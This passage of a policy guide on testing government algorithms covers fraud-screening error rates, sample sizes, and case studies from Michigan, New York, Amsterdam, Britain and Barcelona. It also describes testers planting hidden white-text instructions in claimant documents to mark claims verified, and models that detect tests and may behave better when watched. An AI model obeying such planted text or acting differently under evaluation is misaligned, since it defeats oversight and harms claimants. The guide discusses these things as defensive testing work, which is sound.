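One assessment can't show how common the pasting is, and the questionnaire has since changed. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) added questions about current performance against targets, inputs that could stand in for protected characteristics such as race, and the effect on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. It also requires a department to describe differences in performance between groups of clients and state whether they are justified. These questions are much better, though a team in a hurry could still paste in answers.

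Defenders of self-assessment argue that it makes officials think about awkward matters early and leaves a record. The first claim is plausible. Canada's form asks whether a project needs new policy or legal authority, and since the 2025 revision it also asks for the reason behind the answer. Had Australian officials faced that question in 2015, they would have had to write down an answer on the issue that led to Robodebt's failure. But the officials who dropped the legal warning from the Cabinet proposal could presumably have ticked "no", so someone with legal training and no stake in the budget saving would have had to check the answer.

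The second half is stronger. The department had to publish its answers, so anyone can see the pasted paragraph and the ambiguous 90%. The form also discloses that the department had not analysed the data by gender and other characteristics, and that the system could not give reasons for its output. A journalist, a claimants' lawyer or an auditor can use these disclosures as a starting point. An American agency could leave the same answers unpublished.

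So the critics are right that filling in a form doesn't change the decision of a team that has already made up its mind, and the record it leaves mostly helps after the harm has begun. To stop a bad project before it does harm, an assessment needs a requirement that the team cannot meet by writing more text.

### Stating the conditions for refusal in advance

A practice guide could require the agency to write down, before it sees the vendor's results, what would make it refuse the tool. M-25-21 provides a basis for this, because it requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI when they cannot properly mitigate the risk. It leaves them to decide what "properly" means, usually at a point when they have already spent the money. For the fraud screen, the conditions might be that the agency will not deploy the tool if:

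- it flags more than 2% of honest claims in the agency's own test;
- it finds no more fraud than investigators do now, given the same number of investigations;
- the agency cannot restore a wrongly stopped payment within ten days;
- a legal or privacy objection still has no written answer.

Canada's two rounds suit this well. In the first, at the design stage, the official who will later accept the risk signs the conditions. In the second, before launch, the independent reviewer compares the evidence with each condition and records whether the tool met it. "Unknown" counts as a failure. The vendor's tool, at 5%, would fail the first condition. The agency could then drop the tool, or raise its cut-off score to flag fewer people and test again to see how many frauds it still catches.

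Limits set this early will sometimes be wrong. A 2% limit might rule out a tool that would, on balance, leave claimants better off, so the agency should be able to change the limit. But it should have to publish the old limit, the new one and the reason for the change, signed by the same official. Programme staff who badly want the tool could also choose a lenient limit from the start, say 10%. The official would then be signing a statement that the agency is prepared to hold up 9,800 honest claims a year, four times as many as its investigators hold up now.

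## Testing whether the system works for the task

The fraud-screening agency has written down the limits beyond which it would refuse the vendor's tool, and it now needs measurements to compare with them. Vought leaves the design of the test to the agency, and some design choices, made before anyone runs the tool, can make a bad tool look good.

### What counts as a mistake

The agency should start with the decision the tool will affect, which here is whether to stop a payment while an investigator looks into the claim. If the tool flags an honest claim, a family waits about six weeks for its money. If it misses a fraud, the agency pays someone it shouldn't and may never find out. The two errors harm different people, so the agency needs a separate limit for each.

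To count mistakes, the agency must also know the right answer for every test case, which testers call the ground truth. The outcomes in the agency's own records cost nothing to use, but they show only the frauds that investigators found. Investigators find 600 of the 2,000 frauds each year, so the records list the other 1,400 as honest claims.

Those files would understate the accuracy of a good tool. Suppose a tool flags 11,600 claims, of which 1,800 are fraudulent, and catches recorded and unrecorded frauds at the same rate. Only 540 of its flags would match a recorded fraud, so the test would put the share of correct flags at 4.7% when the true share was 15.5%. The files can also overstate a tool's value. A tool that had learned to flag the sort of person investigators already suspect would agree closely with the files but find little new fraud.

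The agency therefore needs to sample from all the claims it received, including those nobody looked into, and have investigators establish the truth without seeing the tool's score.

### Error rates when fraud is rare

Besides the false positive rate (the share of honest claims flagged), three figures describe how a screening tool performs:

- The miss rate is the share of fraudulent claims that it fails to flag.
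- Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent.
- The base rate is the share of all claims that are fraudulent, here 2%.

If 2,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a tool with a 10% miss rate and a 10% false positive rate flags 1,800 fraudulent claims and 9,800 honest ones. Its precision is 1,800 divided by 11,600, or about 15.5%, so roughly five of every six claims it flags are honest. The vendor could truthfully advertise the tool as 90% accurate, although a tool that never flagged any claim would be 98% accurate.

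Precision is low because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. If the vendor had tested the same tool on cases that were half fraudulent, it would have measured a precision of 90%. If 10% of the cases were fraudulent, precision would be 50%. Test cases therefore have to come from the agency's own claims, in the proportions in which they arrive.

The agency can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the cut-off score. The first row of the table shows how the agency's investigators perform now, and the other rows show how the vendor's tool might perform at three cut-offs.

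| | Frauds found | Honest claims held up | Investigations | Miss rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators now | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 | 70% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tool, high cut-off | 900 | 1,470 | 2,370 | 55% | 1.5% | 38% |
| Tool, vendor's cut-off | 1,400 | 4,900 | 6,300 | 30% | 5% | 22% |
| Tool, low cut-off | 1,800 | 9,800 | 11,600 | 10% | 10% | 15.5% |

Moving from the vendor's cut-off to the low one finds 400 more frauds but holds up 4,900 more honest claims, about 12 for each extra fraud. At the high cut-off, the tool beats the investigators on every measure and meets the 2% limit, which the vendor's cut-off fails. An agency that tested only the vendor's cut-off would have rejected a useful tool. But the agency has to set the limit before it sees this table, because afterwards somebody will find a reason to prefer the cut-off that catches the most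 frauds.

### How many cases are enough

Investigating 5,000 random claims would take this agency's staff more than a year and a half at their current pace. The sample would contain only about 100 fraudulent claims. If the tool missed 10 of them, the true miss rate could be from about 4% to 16%.

Running the tool costs almost nothing, so a cheaper design is for the agency to score all of last year's claims, then investigate a random sample of those the tool flagged and another of those it didn't. At the high cut-off, investigating 400 flagged claims would put the false positive rate at 1.5%, plus or minus about 0.1 percentage points, which is a clear pass.

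Estimating the miss rate precisely still takes many investigations, because the missed frauds are scattered among nearly 98,000 unflagged claims. Investigating 1,500 of those would turn up about 17 frauds, from which the agency could conclude only that the tool misses between 39% and 64% of all fraud. The agency may have to accept that uncertainty, but it can still compare the number of frauds the tool finds with the number its investigators find.

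Statisticians use the rule of three for errors so serious that the agency hopes to see none. If a test of *n* random cases produces no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a system with a 1% error rate would get through 300 cases without an error about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). So 300 cases without an error support a claim that the rate is below about 1%, but not a stronger claim. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the agency needs about 3,000 such cases.

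The agency should apply its limit to the upper end of the range, not to the measured figure. In a test on 4,900 honest claims, 98 wrong flags would be exactly 2%, but the true rate could easily be higher. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, the agency would need to find no more than about 80 wrong flags. It also needs these figures for each main group of claimants, which takes larger samples.

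### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan penalized people for unemployment fraud before it knew what share of its computer system's fraud findings were correct. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used the system, called MiDAS, to identify fraud and impose penalties, often with no staff involved. Government Technology reported that the state charged penalties of four times the disputed amount and collected them by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds.

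A first review of 22,427 cases found a 93% error rate in those the computer had decided, according to the Associated Press (2017). Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count for 62,784 cases in which the accused person had not appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. It began refunding more than $20.8 million.

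The 85% is the share of fraud findings that the state withdrew, so MiDAS's precision was about 15%, much the same as that of the low cut-off tool. It is not the false positive rate, which can't be calculated from the state's review because the review did not report how many honest claimants MiDAS had checked.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains 6,872 of the reversals, all in cases where staff had played some part. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person had worked in weeks they claimed benefits for. The same mistake occurred in Robodebt two years later. The agency had records of quarterly wages, which were a poor measure of what someone earned in a given week.

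The state's review also has a ground truth problem. The agency reversed the averaged cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often would not do, so a reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was honest. The state also reported that in most reversals the person had received money they weren't owed but had not intended fraud. That is hard to reconcile with the 72%, though the 72% describes only one batch. MiDAS may therefore have been better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. But Michigan used it to punish people for fraud, so the definition of a correct finding should have included intent.

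Officials could have caught this without the statistics above by telephoning the claimants and employers in 20 of the computer's findings before sending out penalties. They could have expected to withdraw about 17 of the 20.

### From old claims to a limited pilot

A test on past claims is the cheapest stage and should come first, but closed files contain information that arrived after the decision. The Michigan agency was holding such information in 7.5% of the reversals it explained. A tool given the finished file will perform better in the test than it would have on the day, so testers have to rebuild each file as it stood when the official decided.

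The second stage is a shadow test on live claims. It exposes faults that a test on old files would miss, such as a data feed that arrives two days late or a field that staff no longer fill in. Appeal decisions and internal records raised suspicions that Michigan had corrupted some data when it moved claims from a 30-year-old mainframe into MiDAS, and a test of the model alone would not have found such corruption. A shadow test also gives the fairest comparison with the existing process, because the tool and the investigators work on the same claims in the same weeks. Over three months, the fraud screen would score 25,000 claims and flag about 590 at the high cut-off, which is enough to check its precision again.

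A limited pilot can show what happens once payments stop, which a shadow test cannot. A pilot of 1,000 claims contains only about 20 fraudulent ones, so it adds almost nothing to what the agency knows about the miss rate. The agency should use the pilot to measure how long payments stay stopped, and to check whether claimants can reach someone who can restart them and whether investigators keep up with the flagged claims. If the agency chose the low cut-off with staff for only 3,000 investigations, it would end the year with 8,600 flagged claims uninvestigated.

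In Michigan, such a queue had grown to about 800,000 open fraud investigation cases at the unemployment agency by December 2022, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The agency had made no payments related to nearly 80% of them. Testers cannot predict a backlog like this from an error rate measured on old files.

### Testing a chatbot

A chatbot has no cut-off to adjust, and it may answer the same question differently each time. New York City released one in autumn 2023, as part of its MyCity digital services project, to help business owners check the city's rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that when its reporters and those of THE CITY, another newsroom, tested the chatbot, it could not give the correct minimum wage and said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay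 with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

The city was aware of the danger. Kim, the commissioner for small business services, brought up an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds, and said this "can't happen to government". On the same panel, a co-founder of the contractor Nuvalence said the question in every conversation with the city was "How do we get to yes?", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024).

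After the reports, the city added disclaimers, corrected some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. It stayed online until early February 2026, when a new mayor who had called it "functionally unusable" took it down to save money. The city then announced on the chatbot's web page that the "beta test has ended". By then, the city had been testing the chatbot on the public for more than two years, and journalists had done the checking.

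City lawyers could have written the reporters' questions themselves. An agency can take test questions from its phone logs and emails, and have the officials who normally answer them write down the correct answer and the rule behind it. Some questions should contain a false assumption, such as asking how large a share of the tips an owner may keep, which assumes the owner may keep any. Others should have no safe answer except a referral to a person. The testers should also reword each question, because a model that answers one wording correctly may fail on another.

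Grading answers takes most of the effort. A second language model can grade thousands of them cheaply, but testers should check its grades against human judgments on a representative sample, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises in *Best Practice* (2026). The network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, also warns that automatic grading leads testers to measure whatever a machine can score. MyCity's testers, for example, might check whether an answer cites the right law, when the city needs to know whether a shopkeeper who followed the answer would break the law.

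One run per question is not enough. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study the reliability of AI agents recommend repeated runs and report using five per task. Suppose two chatbots each answer 90% of 300 questions correctly. One always fails the same 30 questions, so the agency can block those topics or fix the source documents. The other has a 10% chance of failing any question, which leaves the agency no particular topic to block. A single run cannot distinguish them, but over five runs the second chatbot would get about 41% of the questions wrong at least once, compared with 10% for the first.

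When an agency runs the same 300 questions five times, the rule of three applies to the 300 questions, not the 1,500 answers. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST tested 22 models and found that two could differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population. The public will ask questions that aren't in the set, so an agency should report accuracy on the wider population, with its margin of error.

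### Guessing and refusing

How often a city's chatbot makes up an answer when it doesn't have one, instead of declining to answer, could matter more than a few points of accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 200, a model that made up answers 60% of the time would give 120 wrong answers and decline the rest, while one that did so 5% of the time would give 10 wrong answers.

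The agency has to measure the guessing rate on the system it will use, because a chatbot that looks up the agency's own documents may guess more or less often than the same model does without them.

A test of a chatbot should count right, wrong and declined answers separately, and set limits on the wrong and declined ones. Without a limit on declined answers, a chatbot that refused every question would pass.

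### Agents and hostile documents

An AI agent can take actions, such as changing a claimant's bank details or issuing a payment, so the severity of its mistakes matters as much as their frequency. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and a model's ability to predict its own failures, had improved only slightly. Newer models may have narrowed the gap between the two, but a purchaser can't infer that from a higher accuracy score.

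On a benchmark of simulated customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The researchers found this by checking the full record of each agent's steps, because the final score would not have shown it. They also found mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, which made some agents look overconfident when they were right. An agency that writes its own answer key should expect a few such errors and look for them before blaming the software.

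A benefits agency could test an AI agent in a copy of its payment system filled with invented claimants, then compare the records before and after each task. It would sort the mistakes by harm and set a limit for each kind. It might tolerate a letter in the wrong format in 2% of tasks, but a payment to the wrong account in fewer than one task in a thousand. By the rule of three, showing that the rate of wrong payments is below that limit with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without one. The agency should also measure how long it takes to shut the agent down.

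Testers also have to try to deceive the system. A claimant could upload a doctor's letter with a line of white text that instructs the model to mark the claim as verified. Staff can plant such instructions in a batch of test documents and count how many succeed. The rule of three doesn't apply to these results, because it requires future cases to resemble the test cases, and an attacker will look for a trick that the testers didn't try.

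### Tests that the model has seen

A model trained on the test questions can score higher than it would on new ones. Testers call this contamination, and published benchmarks are especially vulnerable to it. The usual defence is to keep the questions or the answers private. NIST does this in a testing programme launched in July 2026, in which volunteers submit models to run on unseen data (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, 2026).

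An agency has an advantage in testing because nobody has published its closed claims or phone logs. It can lose that advantage if it sends its test data to the vendor and waits for results, which is one of the methods M-25-21 suggests for systems whose code and data the agency cannot see. The vendor can run the test several times, return the best run and keep the questions. If the agency has no other choice, it should send the cases without the answers and never use them again.

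Querying the vendor's service directly is better because the agency can measure every error rate and repeat each query as often as it likes. It can also change one detail at a time, for instance by submitting the same claim with a different address to see whether the score changes. But it cannot find out what data the vendor trained the model on. Unless the vendor discloses the version number, the agency also cannot tell whether the model it tests today is the one that will score claims next month.

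Some language models also show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will be too optimistic. To guard against this, an agency can make test questions look like real ones, including typing errors, and mix them into live traffic during the shadow test. It can then compare the error rate on those questions with the rate on a sample of genuine ones. This problem doesn't arise with a plain fraud score, which turns a row of numbers into another number.

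### What British and American guidance settles

Officials have more guidance on testing than they did two years ago. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) presents a framework that the British government's testers wrote for every department. The framework covers a system from planning to retirement. It describes nine kinds of test and explains how each differs for written rules, learned models, language models and agents. Because it includes written rules, it would have covered Robodebt. Teams set their performance targets at the planning stage, and testing of a major system usually ends with a recommendation to proceed, proceed with conditions or rework it.

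The framework's numbers are only illustrations, and it is "not a checklist or a rigid standard". It gives 90% accuracy as one example of a pass mark. A team that used that figure for the fraud screen would approve the tool with the low cut-off, which delays 9,800 honest claims a year.

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has concentrated on language models. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on choosing, running and reporting tests that a computer can grade. The international network built on that draft for outside evaluators, but its version leaves out how to write a test and how to interpret the results, the two things the fraud-screening agency most needs.

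A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), comes closer. It offers organisations a four-stage method for designing tests around their own objectives, and it covers statistical models as well as chatbots and agents (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The comment period closed in October.

| Guidance | What it settles | What the agency must still decide |
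|---|---|---|
| Vought | A test must take place, even without access to the model | What to measure, on how many cases, and what counts as a pass |
| Boban | The kinds of test, when to run them, and that targets come first | The value of every target and the size of every sample |
| NIST, benchmark draft | How to choose, run and report automated tests of language models | Whether a benchmark resembles the agency's task, and what score is enough |
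| NIST, TEVV-Athlon draft | A method for designing a test | The objectives, the tests and the limits |

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and in April 2026 the institute still listed measuring agents as ongoing research. According to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*, CAISI has also agreed to write evaluation guidelines and checklists with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, so that agencies can assess their own tools. If these contain numbers, they could be more useful to a benefits office than another general framework.

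General guidance leaves out numbers for the same reason that OMB's memos do. A practice guide that covered only benefit fraud could require staff who cannot see the scores to investigate 400 flagged claims and 1,500 unflagged ones. It could also require the upper end of the false positive range to fall below 2%, followed by three months of shadow testing. A guide for chatbots that advise on the law could require testers to ask each of 300 unpublished questions five times, and bar release if any answer told somebody to break the law.

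The guide would also need a rule about retesting. A tool that just misses the standard has about a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the vendor can adjust it slightly between attempts and take the test ten times, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%. Each retest should use new cases, and the agency should publish the number of attempts alongside the result.

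## Testing for unequal errors between groups

A tool can meet its overall error limit and still make far more errors for one group of claimants. Suppose the fraud-screening tool wrongly flags just under 1.5% of the 98,000 honest claims, which is within the agency's 2% limit. If 5,000 of those claims come from people who speak little English, the tool could be wrongly flagging 10% of those 5,000 claims and only 1% of the rest. The agency therefore has to calculate error rates for each group and decide how large a difference it will accept.

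### What to compare

Testers mostly use one or more of these comparisons:

- The selection-rate ratio is one group's rate of being selected divided by the reference group's rate. Testers can calculate it without knowing who deserved to be selected.
- The gap in false positive rates shows whether honest people in one group are more likely to be flagged.
- The gap in miss rates shows whether the tool overlooks more of the fraud in one group.
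- Precision by group shows whether a flag is more often right for some people than for others.

The usual benchmark for the selection-rate ratio is 0.80. It comes from 1978 US guidelines on hiring tests, which treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) calls the benchmark a rule of thumb with no legal force of its own and notes that neither EU nor Spanish law contains an equivalent number.

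The four-fifths rule was written for employment, where being selected is a benefit. Being flagged for fraud is a disadvantage, so the agency has to invert the rule and treat a ratio above 1.25 as the warning sign. If a tool flags 32% of one group and 16% of another, the ratio is 2.0, which clearly fails. But a vendor could calculate the ratio for people who were *not* flagged, 68% and 84%, and get 0.81, which passes the original 0.8 threshold. This method can hide even larger disparities when flags are rare. A tool that flags 10% of one group and 1% of another scores 0.91 on the vendor's version.

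### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a tool checks claims from two groups of 1,000 claimants each. In group A, 20% of claims are fraudulent, and in group B, 10%. In both groups, the tool fails to flag 20% of the fraudulent claims (its miss rate), and half of the claims it flags are fraudulent (its precision).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 100 |
| Frauds flagged | 160 | 80 |
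| Honest claims flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Honest claims in total | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.9% |

An honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to have a payment stopped. This follows from arithmetic that holds for any tool. If *p* is a group's base rate, the tool flags a share *p* × (1 − miss rate) of the group correctly. For each correct flag it makes (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the honest share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives:

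false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have different base rates, the first term differs, so at least one of the other quantities must differ too. The only exceptions are tools that never flag an honest claim and tools that never find fraud.

The agency could raise the cut-off for group A until the tool flagged only 71 honest people there, which would lower the false positive rate to 8.9%. But the tool would catch fewer frauds, perhaps 110 instead of 160. The miss rate in group A would rise to 45% and precision to 61%, and neither would still match group B's.

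Base rates taken from old files may be wrong, because investigators who have always looked harder at group A will have recorded more fraud there. The agency should estimate the rates from its random sample of claims instead.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to choose between these measures for Smart Check, a model it began developing in 2019 to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications go to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of their investigations of applications, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

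Amsterdam took more precautions than most. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, limited it to 15 inputs, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It carried out privacy and human rights assessments and consulted its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, describes three employees reviewing flagged cases: one to check whether a case deserved investigation, one to investigate and one to decide.

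It also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council got some inputs removed, including age, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

The city measured fairness by the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. This is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which divides by the number of honest members only. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigated Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, published results for the first version of the model. The miss rates below follow from other figures it published.

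| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Miss rate | 56% | 41% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three rows, but Dutch applicants fare worse on precision, because flags on them were more often wrong. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. An honest non-Dutch applicant was 70% more likely to be flagged than an honest Dutch one, but the gap was only 29% on the city's measure, the false positive share. The gap is smaller on that measure because its denominator includes applications that officials had judged worth investigating, which were about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones.

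Even so, the city considered the gap too wide. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as Western ones. The team reweighted the training data so that faulty applications counted for more if they came from Western nationals and for less if they came from non-Western nationals. The reverse held for sound applications. On the city's measure, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. But the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not examined.

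It is mathematically impossible to make groups equal on every measure at once. A more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together, though Smart Check did not. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one bias always increases another.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model was meant to send fewer people to investigators but sent more than before, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

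Some of that reversal could be chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. De Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, saying a pilot that showed such bias would have been very hard to justify. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

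The efficiency results alone justified stopping Smart Check. But applications then went back to caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often in the city's earlier comparison. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at picking out cases, a claim the pilot disproved.

### Britain's advances model

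Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) kept using a model that screens requests from new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for an advance on their first payment. The model refers risky requests to staff, who approve or refuse them. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee had concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP then promised to publish its analysis of bias.

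DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, it reports how likely a request was to be referred and how likely staff were then to refuse it, both relative to a comparison group. It treats ratios outside 0.80 to 1.25 as notable.

| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
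| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 55 to 65 do badly on both measures. The model referred them 2.8 times as often, and those referrals were right much less often. The problem was not new, since the National Audit Office had already noted some evidence of bias towards older claimants, as UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported. (Claimants aged 66 and over have a referral ratio of 49, but they make up only 0.1% of the data.)

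The measures give different results for non-UK nationals, as the formula predicts. The model treats both groups equally when judged by precision, because staff refused about the same share of referrals from each. But non-UK nationals were about 2.3 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred wrongly.

DWP counts a result as good when the two ratios are both above 1 or both below 1, and couples passed on that rule. The rule is poor because a group can pass it and still be wrongly referred more often. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from single claimants, and staff refuse 40 of those 100. On DWP's ratios, the model would refer 83 of every 10,000 requests from couples, and staff would refuse only 8 of those. That leaves 60 single claimants and 75 couples wrongly referred, so couples would be worse off although the model refers them less often. If staff instead refused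 fewer than about 21% of the referred requests from single claimants, fewer couples than single claimants would be wrongly referred. DWP published the ratios without the underlying rates, so readers can't tell which group was worse off.

The department judged that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model in use, but undertook to retrain it and repeat the analysis. Its position is partly reasonable, because the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as a random sample and usually delays payment of a legitimate request that it refers by only one day. A day matters less than the six weeks in the fraud-screening example, though it can still matter to someone with no money for food. The benefit is also small. Schofield (2025), the department's top official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over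 three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff refused, but credited the department's fraud controls as a whole with preventing much more.

Later disclosures have added little about differences between groups. In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors EU citizens' rights in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP had satisfied the IMA, partly with classified information, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. A model that doesn't use nationality can still refer non-UK nationals twice as often if its other inputs vary with nationality.

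In October an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. DWP is testing another model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

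### Equal totals in Barcelona

Breaking results down by group may still not be enough if the test covers only the end of the process. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches jobseekers with employers through a commercial platform called TalentClue. Galdón-Clavell audited about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

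The process has seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst chooses search terms, runs the search on TalentClue, gets back a filtered set of profiles, draws up a shortlist and passes it to the employer, who decides whom to hire.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An audit of the totals would have stopped there. But the shortlisting rates varied with the kind of job:

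| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77 against men of the same age. In 15 of 20 sectors, women's profiles also went to vacancies with lower minimum pay than men's. People aged 55 and over, who are 15.6% of the city's workforce, did not appear, though someone may have removed them from the dataset.

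The audit shows that men and women fared differently, but not whether the disparity came from the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates. The auditors had no data on qualifications, skills or experience, so they could measure selection rates but not errors, such as how many suitable women the analysts passed over. Neither the auditors nor Barcelona Activa could see TalentClue's matching logic. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so, which search terms they used or which candidates the search left out.

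The ratio of 0.786 is very unlikely to be a chance departure from equality, but it also calls for some caution. It is only just below 0.80, and an auditor who checks dozens of categories will find some that fail any threshold. The men's rates in all three salary bands are below their overall rate of 11.89%, so the bands must leave out many entries, presumably those with no salary recorded.

Eticas, Galdón-Clavell's organisation, does audits for clients, and the paper recommends continuous monitoring supported by outside evaluators, which would mean more work for firms like Eticas. The full-time and salary figures don't depend on that recommendation, and Galdón-Clavell acknowledges which of the other findings are based on limited data.

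### Missing data, small groups and intersections

An agency can't compare groups if it doesn't know who belongs to them. According to the Barcelona audit, 24% of records lacked gender and 14.5% lacked country of origin. The 24% probably refers to something other than pipeline entries, because the audit also counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which together make up nearly the whole dataset. DWP asks claimants optional equality questions and won't analyse a trait unless at least 70% of the relevant group answer. Too few of the people its model referred had answered, so the only protected trait it tested was age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. The published analysis has no results for race, sex or disability as the law defines them.

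The 70% rule is sensible because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer, but it lets the department run a model indefinitely without the data to test it. An agency could instead survey a random sample of claimants, tell them that their answers won't affect their claim, and keep the answers from the staff who decide claims. A sample of a few thousand with a high response rate gives better evidence than a million half-completed forms.

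Disparities are harder to measure for small groups. The Barcelona audit found that the agency shortlisted 3.51% of non-binary candidates' entries, 0.295 times the rate for men. That figure is based on 285 entries, ten of which were shortlisted. If the entries are independent, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.54, but they may not be, since one person can account for many entries. The disparity is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

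The fraud-screening agency would have the same problem. Suppose a group submits 1,000 claims a year, of which 980 are honest, and the tool wrongly flags 15 of the honest ones, or 1.5%. Even if the agency investigated every flag in that group for a year, the true rate could be between 0.9% and 2.5%, so the agency couldn't show that the group was within the 2% limit. It can pool several years of claims if the tool and the claimants have stayed much the same. Otherwise it should report the range and leave open whether there is a gap, since the data can neither prove one nor rule it out.

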